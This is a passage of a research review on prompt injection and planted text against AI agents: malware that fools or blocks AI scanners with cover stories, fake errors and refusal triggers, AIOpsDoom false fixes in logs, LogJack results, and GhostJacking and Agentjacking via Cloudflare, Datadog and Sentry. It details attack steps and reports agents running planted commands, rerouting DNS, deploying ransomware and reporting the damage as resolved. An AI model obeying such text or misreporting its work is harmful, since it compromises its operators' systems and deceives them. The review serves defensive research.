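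A month later, Melo (2025), in *Bypassing AI Malware Analysis with Prompt Injection*, got the opposite result with a homemade sample, a calculator that opened a reverse shell whenever the user added two numbers. Google's gemini-cli, a terminal assistant, warned about the hostile code in the original version, but the warning disappeared when Melo added a prompt injection at the top of the source file. Melo changed nothing else, so this is good evidence that the injection caused the failure, although one example can't show how often that would happen. GitHub Copilot also missed the reverse shell, but Melo describes no Copilot run without the injection, so Copilot might have missed it anyway.

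The two tests used different models, programs and wording. Melo's text also included a preparatory step based on earlier research, while Skynet's contained only an order. Skynet's failure is therefore better evidence that this order was weak than that AI analysts can resist planted text.

Other attackers have used bare orders. Koi Security found one in an npm package that posed as an add-on for ESLint, a popular tool for checking code. In an unused string, the attacker told the reader to forget everything and accept the code as legitimate. The package first appeared in February 2024 and had 18,988 downloads when The Hacker News (2025) reported on it. Those downloads don't show that the string worked on any scanner, and Koi's scanner flagged the package because of the string.

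### A cover story for spyware

Security software, like spyware, watches other programs, resists removal and sends data to a distant server. Choi, Jung and colleagues used this resemblance to give malware a cover story. They added a non-executing section to each program, containing text that presents the file as part of a real security product. The text explains the suspicious behaviour in the style of release notes, and the file's version number, date and size match the story. An earlier draft of the text, which justified particular system functions by name, worked less well because some models recognised it as an excuse written for analysts.

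Before any tampering, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs as malicious. The cover story changed 30 of those 35 verdicts to benign, while planted orders changed none. On Linux programs, the story changed 16 of 40 verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant, but they often rated the files as less severe or expressed less confidence. Lower severity ratings could help an attacker if analysts review the most severe files first.

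As with forged approvals in logs, the model accepts a false fact without disobeying its operator. When the researchers told Gemini to verify claims before trusting them, it still called 15 of the 35 programs benign. A check outside the model could do better. For example, software could look for the vendor's digital signature, which the attack does not forge.

### How much planted text helps

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its network, found a script containing thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI, written in several languages. The script belonged to customers who were using the service to disguise network traffic. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a follow-up test in which researchers added such notices to 100 malicious or abusive scripts and made 18,400 requests to seven models.

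On one of the cheaper models, 20 or fewer notices lowered the detection rate from 90% to 67%. Adding a thousand often raised detection, because models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. Cloudflare concludes that notices work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. Detection averaged 53% for those files, compared with 67% for the original scripts, and rose to 99% when notices made up more than a quarter of the file.

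File size could explain much of that pattern. A handful of notices makes up less than 1% of a file only if the file is large, and the models did badly on large files. They detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, with or without notices. An attacker may gain more by burying malicious code in a large, legitimate software library than by adding text addressed to the model.

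Cloudflare recommends removing comments from a script before the model reads it. This loses little useful information, since comments do nothing when the script runs, but it doesn't help with compiled programs, where the planted text is in strings that an analyst may need.

With a thousand notices, two of the stronger models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it compared results by share of comments, so the 99% detection rate covers only requests that produced a usable verdict. An automated system that blocks a script only after a "malicious" verdict would have let through the scripts that got no usable verdict.

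### False reports of a broken analysis

To get a false verdict, an attacker has to persuade the model that the evidence is harmless. Preventing any verdict can be easier, because the model may stop before reporting the malware even if it recognises it. Seymour lists this denial of analysis among attackers' aims.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes malware apparently built for this purpose. It is a backdoor for Macs that lets its operator control the machine remotely and steal browser data and stored passwords. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, examined it after Apple added a detection rule in early June. SentinelLABS has high confidence that the malware belongs to a group aligned with North Korea, partly because Apple's rule is from a family of rules associated with earlier North Korean activity.

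The file contains 38 fabricated system messages totaling about 3.5 kilobytes. The markers around them imitate those an automated analysis program might use to separate its own instructions from the sample, much as Nakajima's scheduled task imitated the end of a forensic record. Some messages report that a login token has expired, that memory or disk space has run out, or that operations keep failing, and others falsely warn of injection vulnerabilities. An agent that believed them could reasonably stop or report only part of its analysis.

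None of the 38 messages has to claim that the malware is safe, so a filter that looks for forced "benign" verdicts could miss them all. The failure might also look ordinary, because analysis programs do run out of memory. An operator who saw that explanation might restart the job or move on without suspecting the sample.

SentinelLABS inferred the messages' likely purpose from the file itself and reports no test of whether they work. VirusTotal's static engines still did not detect the sample on 23 June, but this isn't evidence that the messages work, because such engines don't need a language model to reach a result. There is also no known case of a victim being missed because the messages misled an AI analyst.

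### Text that triggers a refusal

To prevent misuse, model makers train their systems to refuse some requests, and many also run a separate safety filter on the model's inputs and outputs. Malware authors can exploit these protections by including text that triggers a refusal, which stops the analysis.

Anthropic made it unusually easy to trigger a refusal in its Claude models. It provided a test string that caused one every time, so that developers could check that their applications handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that an attacker could put the string in any document, log or tool result that Claude would read. If the application kept the string in the conversation history, every later request would also fail until someone removed it. Anthropic had changed this behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer worked this way.

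The string turned up that same month in connection with Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their software packages. A group called TeamPCP released what appeared to be the worm's source code on 12 May, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026). SentinelLABS places the string in the leaked code. OX Security's first-hand report, also titled *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source*, instead places it on a GitHub account that also held a modified copy of the code. OX thought the string was meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analysing that account, but could not establish whether the owner belonged to TeamPCP. Dataminr (2026) attributes the tactic to the group and describes refusal strings in repositories that attackers controlled. Neither report shows that the worm carried the string onto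 victims' computers.

On 8 June 2026, in a campaign called Hades, attackers published infected versions of Python packages used in biology and machine learning. They used a credential stealer from the Shai-Hulud family. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) describes a JavaScript file of more than five megabytes that begins with a 99-line comment. The comment imitates a classified briefing, with a statement that all safety rules are suspended and a request for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. The working code is on line 101. The attackers presumably expect an AI model analysing the file to refuse the request, and a scanner that stops at the refusal will not report the code below.

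StepSecurity (2026) instead reads the header as telling the model to ignore the code below and classify the package as verified and clean. Raj printed only part of the comment, so the header might contain both this instruction and the request meant to trigger a refusal. That would give the attacker two chances, since a model that did not refuse might still follow the instruction.

The header did not keep Hades hidden for long. Raj's employer, Endor Labs, reported six of the packages, and the Python registry quarantined them within 30 minutes of publication. The attackers had uploaded them with a JavaScript program that Python developers would not normally use to publish packages, which was suspicious regardless of how a model interpreted the file. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis with a similar conclusion, that searches for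 known patterns, attempts to unscramble the code and rules based on behaviour all still work.

Early detection of this kind also biases the public record. Researchers write about samples that somebody caught, so they are less likely to report one whose text worked perfectly. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that the method fails.

### One file on several models

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software company JFrog, tested a refusal-triggering sample on AI models. The sample came from another recent Shai-Hulud wave and began with text about classified weapons documents. Cohen submitted the same file through chat websites, the programming interfaces that automated scanners use, and Claude Code, and also to a model running locally.

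Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis every time. Gemini identified the malware on its chat website, but a filter blocked its response through the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code. A company could therefore test Gemini on the website, see it identify the malware, and then build a scanner on the programming interface that returned nothing for the same file.

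In the blocked cases, Cohen could read the answer as the model generated it. The model was already pointing out the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text too, when the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. The planted text had not deceived the model, so a more capable model would not have helped.

Cohen does not report testing the file without the weapons text. Cohen says these filters also look for malware, so the hostile code alone might have triggered some of the refusals. The test also involved only one file, and companies often adjust their filters. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* mentions another informal trial, in which a user gave the Hades file to Anthropic's Fable model and the chat paused. That trial has the same weakness, but both show that a security team can ask for an analysis of real malware and receive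 none.

### When no answer counts as clean

A refusal helps the attacker only if the rest of the system lets the file through. Some scanners record whether the model found a problem, and a refusal contains no finding. If the software treats the missing finding as a pass, the package reaches developers marked as clean, a result the model never returned. Although the agent only stopped working, the scanner as a whole has become a double agent because it appears to have checked the file.

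Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) recommends that a scanner escalate any file it refuses to analyse and never clear it. Cohen likewise advises sending such files to conventional analysis, a sandbox or a person. Escalation removes the attacker's easiest gain but creates extra work, which an attacker could increase by putting the same text in hundreds of worthless packages. Conventional tools can handle much of that work. They could flag Cohen's sample, for instance, because it ran a script during installation although the package supposedly contained only type definitions, which don't need to run anything.

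Attackers have also started to combine these methods. Socket, a company that scans software packages, reports an npm package that contains planted instructions, comments meant to trigger safety filters, and enough extra text to flood the model's context. Escalating files that the model refuses to analyze would counter the safety-filter comments, but a model flooded with text may still confidently label a package benign, as the results for large files in Cloudflare's test suggest.

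## False remedies planted in logs

When a website starts to fail, an IT-operations agent reads the logs and other telemetry, works out a root cause, and proposes or applies a fix. An attacker can plant a plausible cause and a harmful fix in the logs. The planted text doesn't need to contain a command, because the operator has already asked the agent for a fix and the text supplies one.

In a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Pasquini and colleagues automated this attack with a tool called AIOpsDoom. AIOps is short for AI for IT operations. Pasquini said in an interview for CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025) that these agents make good targets because their administrator privileges let them install software or change how a network routes its traffic, whereas an ordinary assistant might only leak information.

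### A shortcut for the agent

The researchers call their method adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a way to score well without doing its job. Pasquini's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust, so it drops the dust and collects it again. Repair agents can take similar shortcuts. According to *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, a program that just kept restarting parts of the system could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark by clearing the alert without fixing the defect.

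Those shortcuts exist by accident. In the adversarial version, an attacker creates one by leaving a ready-made diagnosis where the agent will find it. The name goes slightly beyond what the experiments show. Nothing rewarded the agents during the attack, and the researchers did not test whether the agents used the diagnosis to avoid work. The agents may simply have accepted a false statement in the evidence, as triage models accepted forged approvals.

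The researchers call the two parts of the planted text the lead and the body. The lead gives a cause that fits the alert, and the body gives a fix for that cause. An attacker who triggers the alert can write the diagnosis before the fault exists. AIOpsDoom also labels the text as a solution or as a hint from a human. In an extended version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues report that these labels helped most against the more capable models.

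### From a port scan to an old database

The paper illustrates the attack with an online shop that uses MySQL, a common database program. The attacker doesn't know which agent or model the shop uses, or what its systems log. The attacker first scans the shop's public connections to learn which programs and versions it runs, then picks a change that would weaken the shop, in this case a downgrade to MySQL 5.5. In the experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote the planted texts from the scan results, the expected alert and the fix the attacker wanted.

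Next, the attacker provokes errors that the shop will log. A crawler finds the pages and forms that accept input. A fuzzer, a program that sends malformed input, then puts the planted text into headers, cookies, form fields and the URLs of nonexistent pages. In the shop example, it requests an unknown product and puts the text in the Referer header, which normally names the page a visitor came from. The shop logs the unknown product and the text together. The attack can work even if many of these requests don't get the text into the log. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 log entries containing the text.

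The third step is to get the agent to run. The attacker requests a missing page a hundred times, and the shop's monitoring raises an alert about the number of errors. The requests that plant the text can often trigger the alert as well. If the agent runs on a schedule instead, the attacker only has to wait.

The agent then collects metrics and logs, reads the planted text, and recommends a downgrade to MySQL 5.5 to resolve a compatibility problem. If it works autonomously, it can also carry out the downgrade. The attacker can then exploit a known flaw in the old version, CVE-2016-6662. NVD's *CVE-2016-6662*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists MySQL 5.5 releases up to 5.5.52 as affected. The flaw lets a user change the database's configuration to run code with root privileges, which give full control of the machine.

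This last step is harder than the illustration suggests. The downgrade would make a break-in easier, but NVD describes the flaw as one that local users can exploit, so an outsider would still need some access to the database, perhaps through a second flaw in the website. The planted text would also have to cause a downgrade to an affected release, and NVD does not list the later 5.5 releases as affected. Pasquini and colleagues did not test the MySQL example, and their experiments used other harmful fixes.

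An attacker could also make the false fix appear to work. The attacker's own requests triggered the alert, so it will clear if the attacker stops sending them once the agent has acted. An operator who checks only the alert will conclude that the downgrade solved the problem.

### What the success rate counts

Pasquini and colleagues attacked three test applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site. They tested two agent designs, each running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with three harmful fixes. The first fix added the attacker's software repository, the second replaced a component with a supposedly vulnerable version, and the third switched health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. It succeeded in 82% of trials against the more elaborate agent design running on GPT-4.1.

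The hotel site was the hardest target, also at 82%. An outsider could write only to its logs of requested web addresses, and URL encoding garbled the text.

A trial counted as a success if another model judged that the agent's proposed fix matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 runs by hand and found no mistakes in that model's judgements. The 90% is therefore a rate of bad recommendations and does not directly measure how often a machine would be compromised. Where a person must approve the fix, the outcome depends on how convincing the recommendation is, and the agents made it more convincing by adding true details. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the planted text had not mentioned, and included it in the false diagnosis.

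One of the planted fixes contained an error that a careful agent could have noticed. It recommended a "downgrade" to nginx 1.25.3, but the social network ran OpenResty 1.15.8.1, a web server that is built on nginx and follows its version numbers, so the recommended release was newer. The agents accepted this fix in all 20 trials on the social network. This is good evidence that they did not check the fix against what they knew about the server. It is a weak demonstration of harm, because the change would not have restored an older version.

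The applications in these trials had no real fault, so the only other explanation for the errors was the true one, that somebody was sending bad requests. If there had been a real fault, the agents would have had evidence of another cause and the planted diagnosis might have convinced them less often, but an attacker can avoid this problem by attacking when nothing is broken.

To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections, using the setup where the original attack had worked best. None succeeded, and in 54% of the runs the agent recognised the entries as malicious. But the standard injections both removed the plausible cause and added conspicuous text, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a request to play a character, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

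Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, found a similar pattern in seven models doing other kinds of work. They compared planted instructions that abandoned the user's task with ones that sought a wrong answer resembling the right one, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. With three attempts per task, the second kind succeeded more often on every model. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate on language tasks was 3.2% for the first kind and 36.7% for the second. These attacks still contained instructions and did not use logs, but the results make it less likely that Pasquini and colleagues' finding is peculiar to repair agents.

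### A repair that installed ransomware

The AIOpsDoom trials ended when an agent proposed a fix. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) shows what can happen when an agent applies one. Arrucha works for Straiker, a company that sells protection for AI agents, and staged the attack on a fictional coffee shop. The agent could change the shop's Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs in isolated packages called containers.

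The attacker made one failed login attempt, entering a record in the format of OpenTelemetry, a common telemetry standard, in place of a username. The record contained a report that a monitoring component had lost its connection, three measurements that agreed with each other, and repair steps, the first of which was to install a new container. The agent installed it, and the container had enough privileges to escape its isolation and take over the host machine. The attacker then used that access to encrypt the shop's files.

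The agent noticed the outage it had caused and began restarting the damaged programs. For 20 minutes, a watchdog program in the ransomware undid each repair.

Arrucha gives no success rate, and the agent's instructions made this attack unusually easy. The instructions described a failed login alongside a health record showing an unavailable component, and directed the agent to apply the remedy. The attacker's record matched that description exactly. The demonstration is still useful because it traces the whole attack, from text in a username field to a damaged system. The attack also depended heavily on settings outside the model, since the agent had permission to create any container and nothing in the cluster blocked privileged ones.

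### Planted commands in cloud logs

In April 2026, Shah tested a wider range of models with LogJack, a benchmark for agents that debug cloud systems. It has 32 attack payloads in records such as application logs, error reports and the output of software builds. Some contain obvious signs of an attack, while others look like ordinary maintenance notes and cite an invented procedure number. Unlike the AIOpsDoom texts, the payloads include the command to run, such as one that would widen an account's permissions, send data out or download and run a program.

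Shah gave eight models tools for reading logs and running commands, and ran each payload five times, for 160 trials per model. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. Shah counted a hijack when the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word, and separately counted trials with any dangerous command. As controls, Shah used ten harmless records, also run five times each. In another set of trials, the operator's instructions were to report findings and not carry out any fixes.

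| Model | Planted command, word for word | Any dangerous command | Dangerous command on harmless controls | Planted command despite an instruction not to carry out fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
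| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Six of the payloads aimed at remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code of their choice on someone else's machine. Six of the eight models ran at least some of these commands. Llama and Gemini ran them in 29 of 30 trials, and neither Claude model ran any.

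Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of the harmless controls, where nobody had planted anything, so the attack does not account for all of its 99.4%. Its 86.2% is harder to explain away because those logs contained no command to copy. Even so, Llama may have needed little prompting to issue dangerous commands. Some of the controls were reports of incidents that engineers had already resolved, with the completed steps listed. Shah included them to test whether models would run the old commands again, a tendency that is dangerous even without an attacker.

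The word-for-word rate probably understates the problem for Devstral and Kimi. Both issued dangerous commands far more often on the attack records than on the controls, but usually not in the attacker's exact words. Devstral sometimes treated the log as an authority. It ran one planted command in all five trials, and its output before the command included the explanation "The resolution is documented in the logs."

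The exact percentages are less certain than they would be with 160 independent trials, because repeated trials of one payload tend to agree. GPT-4o, for example, resisted one obvious payload in all five trials and obeyed one disguised payload in all five. The results therefore depend heavily on the particular 32 texts that Shah wrote.

### Models that noticed the attack

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 72% of trials and never ran a planted command as written. But it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of trials while investigating or trying to repair the supposed fault. It issued none on the harmless control records, so something in the attack records probably prompted them. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the injection in 80% of trials and issued dangerous commands in 15.6%. The attack may not have raised that rate overall, because Opus also issued dangerous commands on 18%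 of the control records.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a payload as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". An attacker could exploit it by adding an obvious threat for the model to remove, so that the remaining command looks safe. Shah does not report how often this happened, and an edited command does not count as a hijack in the table.

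*MetaPI* (2026), a set of prompt injection tests for agents, describes a related failure in which an agent recognises that text came from outside but still acts on a harmful value in it. A product should therefore be measured by which commands its model runs after detecting injections, not by how many injections the model detects.

When the models were told not to carry out fixes, Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, while the rate for the other seven fell to between 0% and 1.9%. An agent given this instruction no longer repairs anything. Shah counted commands and did not check what the models wrote in their reports, so a model that followed the instruction could still have recommended the attacker's fix to a person, which is enough for AIOpsDoom to work.

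### Why filters missed the text

Many companies place a filter in front of the model to detect prompt injections. Pasquini and colleagues tested three such filters on the AIOpsDoom texts, checking each line of the agent's input separately. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 detected none of the texts, and DataSentinel, a research system, detected 15%. None of the three flagged a harmless line, but this means little for PromptShields and Prompt-Guard2 because they flagged nothing.

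DataSentinel's 15% might be more useful than it looks, because an attack leaves many copies of the text, and catching a few could warn the operator even if the rest reached the agent. There would be no such warning for some texts if the filter caught every copy of certain texts and none of others, and the paper does not give enough detail to tell whether it did.

Shah's results were similar. Of the 32 payloads, Microsoft's filter caught one, the most obvious, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI also caught one, but wrongly flagged a harmless control. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls, so it could not detect the payloads. Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that its reward programme does not cover bypasses of its safety filters.

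The two studies explain the filters' failures differently. Pasquini and colleagues mainly blame the text's meaning. Filters look for text that tries to replace the agent's task, and a false diagnosis appears to help with it. Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, add that the filters fail because this attack is too unlike their training examples, not because they are broken. Shah blames the log format. All the filters that inspected the payloads caught the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding timestamps, error levels and service names.

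Shah's test is the better evidence on the effect of format because it left the payload unchanged. Its result may not apply to AIOpsDoom, whose texts contain no explicit command for a filter to recognise. Pasquini and colleagues did not test their texts outside the logs, so it's unclear whether a false diagnosis escapes detection on its own. They propose a tool called AIOpsShield that removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it.

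Filters did much better in a newer test. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, put a filter in front of a security agent, and it caught 94.5% of 200 hostile texts in log form. The texts came from collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce harmful content. Such prompts look out of place in a server log, unlike a suggestion to upgrade the server. The result shows that a filter can detect hostile text despite log formatting, but not that it would detect a false remedy.

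### From IT operations to security

Pasquini and colleagues argue that their attack "readily" transfers to AI agents in a SOC. Like the agents they attacked, SOC agents read telemetry that outsiders can write to and start work when an alert arrives. But the researchers did not test a security agent, and the comparison is stronger for some parts of the attack than for others.

Getting the text to the agent should be at least as easy in a SOC, where monitoring systems record hostile requests by design. An extra experiment provides the closest evidence on whether the agent would believe the text. The alert in that experiment reported 30 failed logins within a minute. Security teams see such alerts constantly, because they can mean that someone is guessing passwords. One planted text claimed that a flaw in the web server had allowed the password guessing and recommended an upgrade from the attacker's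 repository. The attack succeeded in all ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, and the trials covered only one application and one agent design running on GPT-4.1.

The agent in that experiment was still assigned to restore a service. A security agent is instructed to look for attackers, which might make it more suspicious of a log entry that contains repair advice. None of these studies tested whether it does. Pandey and Bhujang did attack a security model's recommendations, but they tried to make it advise doing nothing, whereas a false remedy is meant to make the agent do something harmful.

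An attacker would also have to change the remedies, because security agents usually try to contain intruders and rarely replace database software. In a SOC, the attacker might blame an alert on a faulty detection rule and suggest switching the rule off, or identify a genuine administrator's account as the source of an attack and suggest disabling it. These adaptations are plausible, but none of these studies measured how often they work.

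Security agents are beginning to take on repair work, though, and they are not yet good at it. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models the disk of a compromised server along with its security alerts, and asked for a report and a repair plan. No model found and fixed every problem on any of the ten servers. The models reliably handled problems that the alerts exposed but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. An attacker who can trigger alerts and plant an explanation beside them could exploit this dependence.

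Koutidis and colleagues identify AIOpsDoom as the threat to their security agent's inputs, and they respond by limiting what the agent can do. The model chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address, stopping a process or disabling a user, and other software writes the command. An agent built this way could not propose the MySQL downgrade. An attacker could still influence which action the model chooses and its target, so a false diagnosis could lead the agent to block a healthy server.

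## Security alerts that carry commands, and agents that pass them on

The AIOpsDoom trials tested agents that were trying to restore a service. In August 2026, Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up that sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated a similar attack on an agent reviewing a security alert. Barak Sternberg, Nevo Poran and Ron Bobrov called it GhostJacking and presented it at DEF CON 34. CovertSwarm's *raid files defcon34 special* lists their talk under a title that begins "Your WAF blocked us, that was the exploit", where WAF means web application firewall.

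### From a blocked request to a hijacked domain

The attacker plants text in the User-Agent header of a request that Cloudflare's firewall is sure to block and log. According to SC Media, the text imitates a security scanner's output. It describes a "finding" about the domain's DNS records, which direct traffic to the right machines, and presents the attacker's change as the fix.

The attack continues only when someone asks an agent to review the block. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent was Cursor, a coding assistant with one MCP connection for reading Cloudflare's data and another for changing settings. Cursor read the false finding, changed the domain's A record, which holds its network address, and added a CNAME record, which makes one name an alias of another. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent then reports the issue as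 resolved. The analyst sees that an attack was blocked and a repair completed, while the site's visitors go to the attacker's domain.

Tenet says the changes can reroute email too. Email delivery normally uses a different kind of record, called MX, which names the mail server, so this would work only if the changes covered that server's name. Even without the email, an attacker who receives the web traffic can copy the login page and collect passwords.

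Tenet reports that the attack worked "9 times out of 10" against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. If that means ten trials, the true rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even the low end is surprising, because the same model never ran a planted command verbatim in Shah's 160 LogJack trials.

Shah's agents had general tools for running commands, whereas Tenet's had a connection for changing Cloudflare settings, and a DNS correction may look more routine than a shell command. The wording probably mattered too. Shah gave every model the same texts, while an attacker can keep revising a text until it works. Tenet did this in a separate laboratory test, where one AI session wrote attacks and used the refusals of another to find wording it would accept, until the second session ran the attack. Tenet does not say whether it developed the Cloudflare text this way. If it did, LogJack understates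 the risk from attackers who can test their wording on the product they are targeting.

Reviewing a firewall block is security work, but Cursor and Claude Code are general coding assistants. Tenet did not test the dedicated triage agents that Microsoft and Google sell, which have different instructions and permissions. Cloudflare's own alert-analysis agents, which Cloudflare (2026) described two months after the talk, receive evidence collected by fixed code and make recommendations to human analysts. A false finding could still get into that evidence, because the code copies an attacker's text unchanged, but the attacker would then have to convince a person as well.

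### Fake errors in Datadog and Sentry

The other two versions of GhostJacking don't need a firewall. Datadog collects logs and measurements from its customers' systems, and Sentry collects error reports from its customers' applications. Both issue keys that a website's code uses to send reports from visitors' browsers. Because the browser needs the key, it is in the page's source code, where anyone can copy it and use it to send their own reports.

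In the Datadog attack, the planted report is a fake "urgent diagnostic" alert with a fix attached. When an engineer asks the agent to check for errors, it runs the attacker's command through npx, which downloads and runs npm packages. Tenet demonstrated this on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The downloaded package stole cloud credentials and other secrets the agent could read.

Tenet had already published the Sentry attack in June, under the name Agentjacking. Sentry's MCP server returns error reports to the agent formatted in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and code. The attacker writes Markdown into the error message and the names of its context fields. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that the injected text, which includes a "Resolution" section with a command, looks identical to Sentry's own template. When the developer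 asks the agent to fix unresolved issues, the agent runs the command with the developer's permissions.

This is forged structure again, except that the outsider also chose some of the field names.

Security software on the developer's machine has little to detect. The developer started the agent and gave it access to Sentry and npx, and developers routinely run npx. Tenet calls this an "Authorized Intent Chain", meaning the agent had permission to take every step.

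Tenet also told the agents to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the code. Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent mistakes the fix for the result of its own investigation, so it doesn't apply a warning about outside data. That is plausible, but the failed warnings don't establish it, since they may have been too weak to outweigh a convincing report. Warnings do help with some tasks, such as the log labelling that Pandey and Bhujang tested.

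### Exposure, laboratory tests and field trials

Tenet's figures measure several different things, and news reports often ran them together.

| Figure | What Tenet counted | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 48 | Organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare MCP setup | Exposure |
| Over 2,700 | Datadog client tokens found in public | Exposure |
| 2,388 | Organisations with public Sentry identifiers | Exposure |
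| 9 in 10 | Successes of the Cloudflare attack on Claude Code | Laboratory test |
| 85% | Successes of Agentjacking across several coding agents | Probably laboratory tests |
| Over 100 | Organisations where agents ran Tenet's harmless package | Claimed field trial |

A public Sentry identifier is meant to let strangers submit error reports. An organisation can be compromised only if it also has an agent that reads those reports, someone who asks the agent to fix the errors, and settings that let it run the command. The Datadog tokens also don't show by themselves that an organisation is vulnerable. The Cloudflare figure is closer to a count of vulnerable organisations because it covers setups with an agent connection, though Tenet may have missed some.

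Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* claims that half of the Fortune 500 is vulnerable. That figure seems to rest on the shares of those companies that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%), but a company can use either service without connecting an agent to it. Tenet confirmed a susceptible Cloudflare setup at six Fortune 500 companies, or about 1%.

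The field trial would be the strongest evidence if its details proved reliable. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports more than 100 agents acting on injected errors "in controlled testing", but it also reports confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes AI assistants at more than 100 organisations running Tenet's test package, one of them at a technology company worth about $250 billion. Those agents would have had their owners' real settings and permissions, which a laboratory can only imitate. None of these accounts states whether the organisations had agreed to take part.

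The count also depends on how Tenet identified the agents. Security scanners routinely download and run new packages from public registries, and a curious developer might paste the command into a terminal. Either could be mistaken for an agent unless the package collected enough information to tell them apart.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes the 85% success rate to controlled tests, while Infosecurity Magazine puts it next to the "over 100 real-world targets". Controlled tests are the more plausible source, because to calculate a rate for the field trial, Tenet would need to know how many organisations had agents that read a fake error, and it could hardly have known that from outside. The 85% also cannot be the share of exposed organisations that Tenet compromised, since 100 out of 2,388 is about 4%.

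There is no confirmed criminal use of either attack. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported GhostJacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says it is unclear whether anyone has exploited Agentjacking. A victim might not notice an attack, though, because the logs would show only a developer's assistant doing what it had permission to do.

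### What the platforms can fix

Tenet reported its findings to Sentry on 3 June 2026 and to Datadog and Cloudflare the same month. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string from the test. An attacker could avoid that filter by changing the string. In Tenet's summary, all three platforms accept that they cannot fix the problem on their side, which supports Tenet's argument for protecting the agent instead.

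Sentry has to accept error reports from strangers' browsers, because many errors occur there, and a browser can't prove that an error was genuine. But Sentry controls how its MCP server presents the reports. It could neutralise outsiders' Markdown so that a planted "Resolution" no longer looked like Sentry's own advice. Google made a similar change after Tenable's report, when it removed clickable links from log summaries. Neutralising the Markdown might help only a little, since Choi and colleagues' forged records worked almost as well on GPT-5.2 even when their punctuation was inexact.

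The same talk also covered an ordinary bug in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. The program restricts where the model can send data, but its network gateway accepted an access token that Tenet's researchers had taken from their own environment and planted in a document. This let them send the victim's data out. Anthropic fixed the bug before the talk. No comparable patch could fix the three log attacks, because they depend on an agent treating a false report as true.

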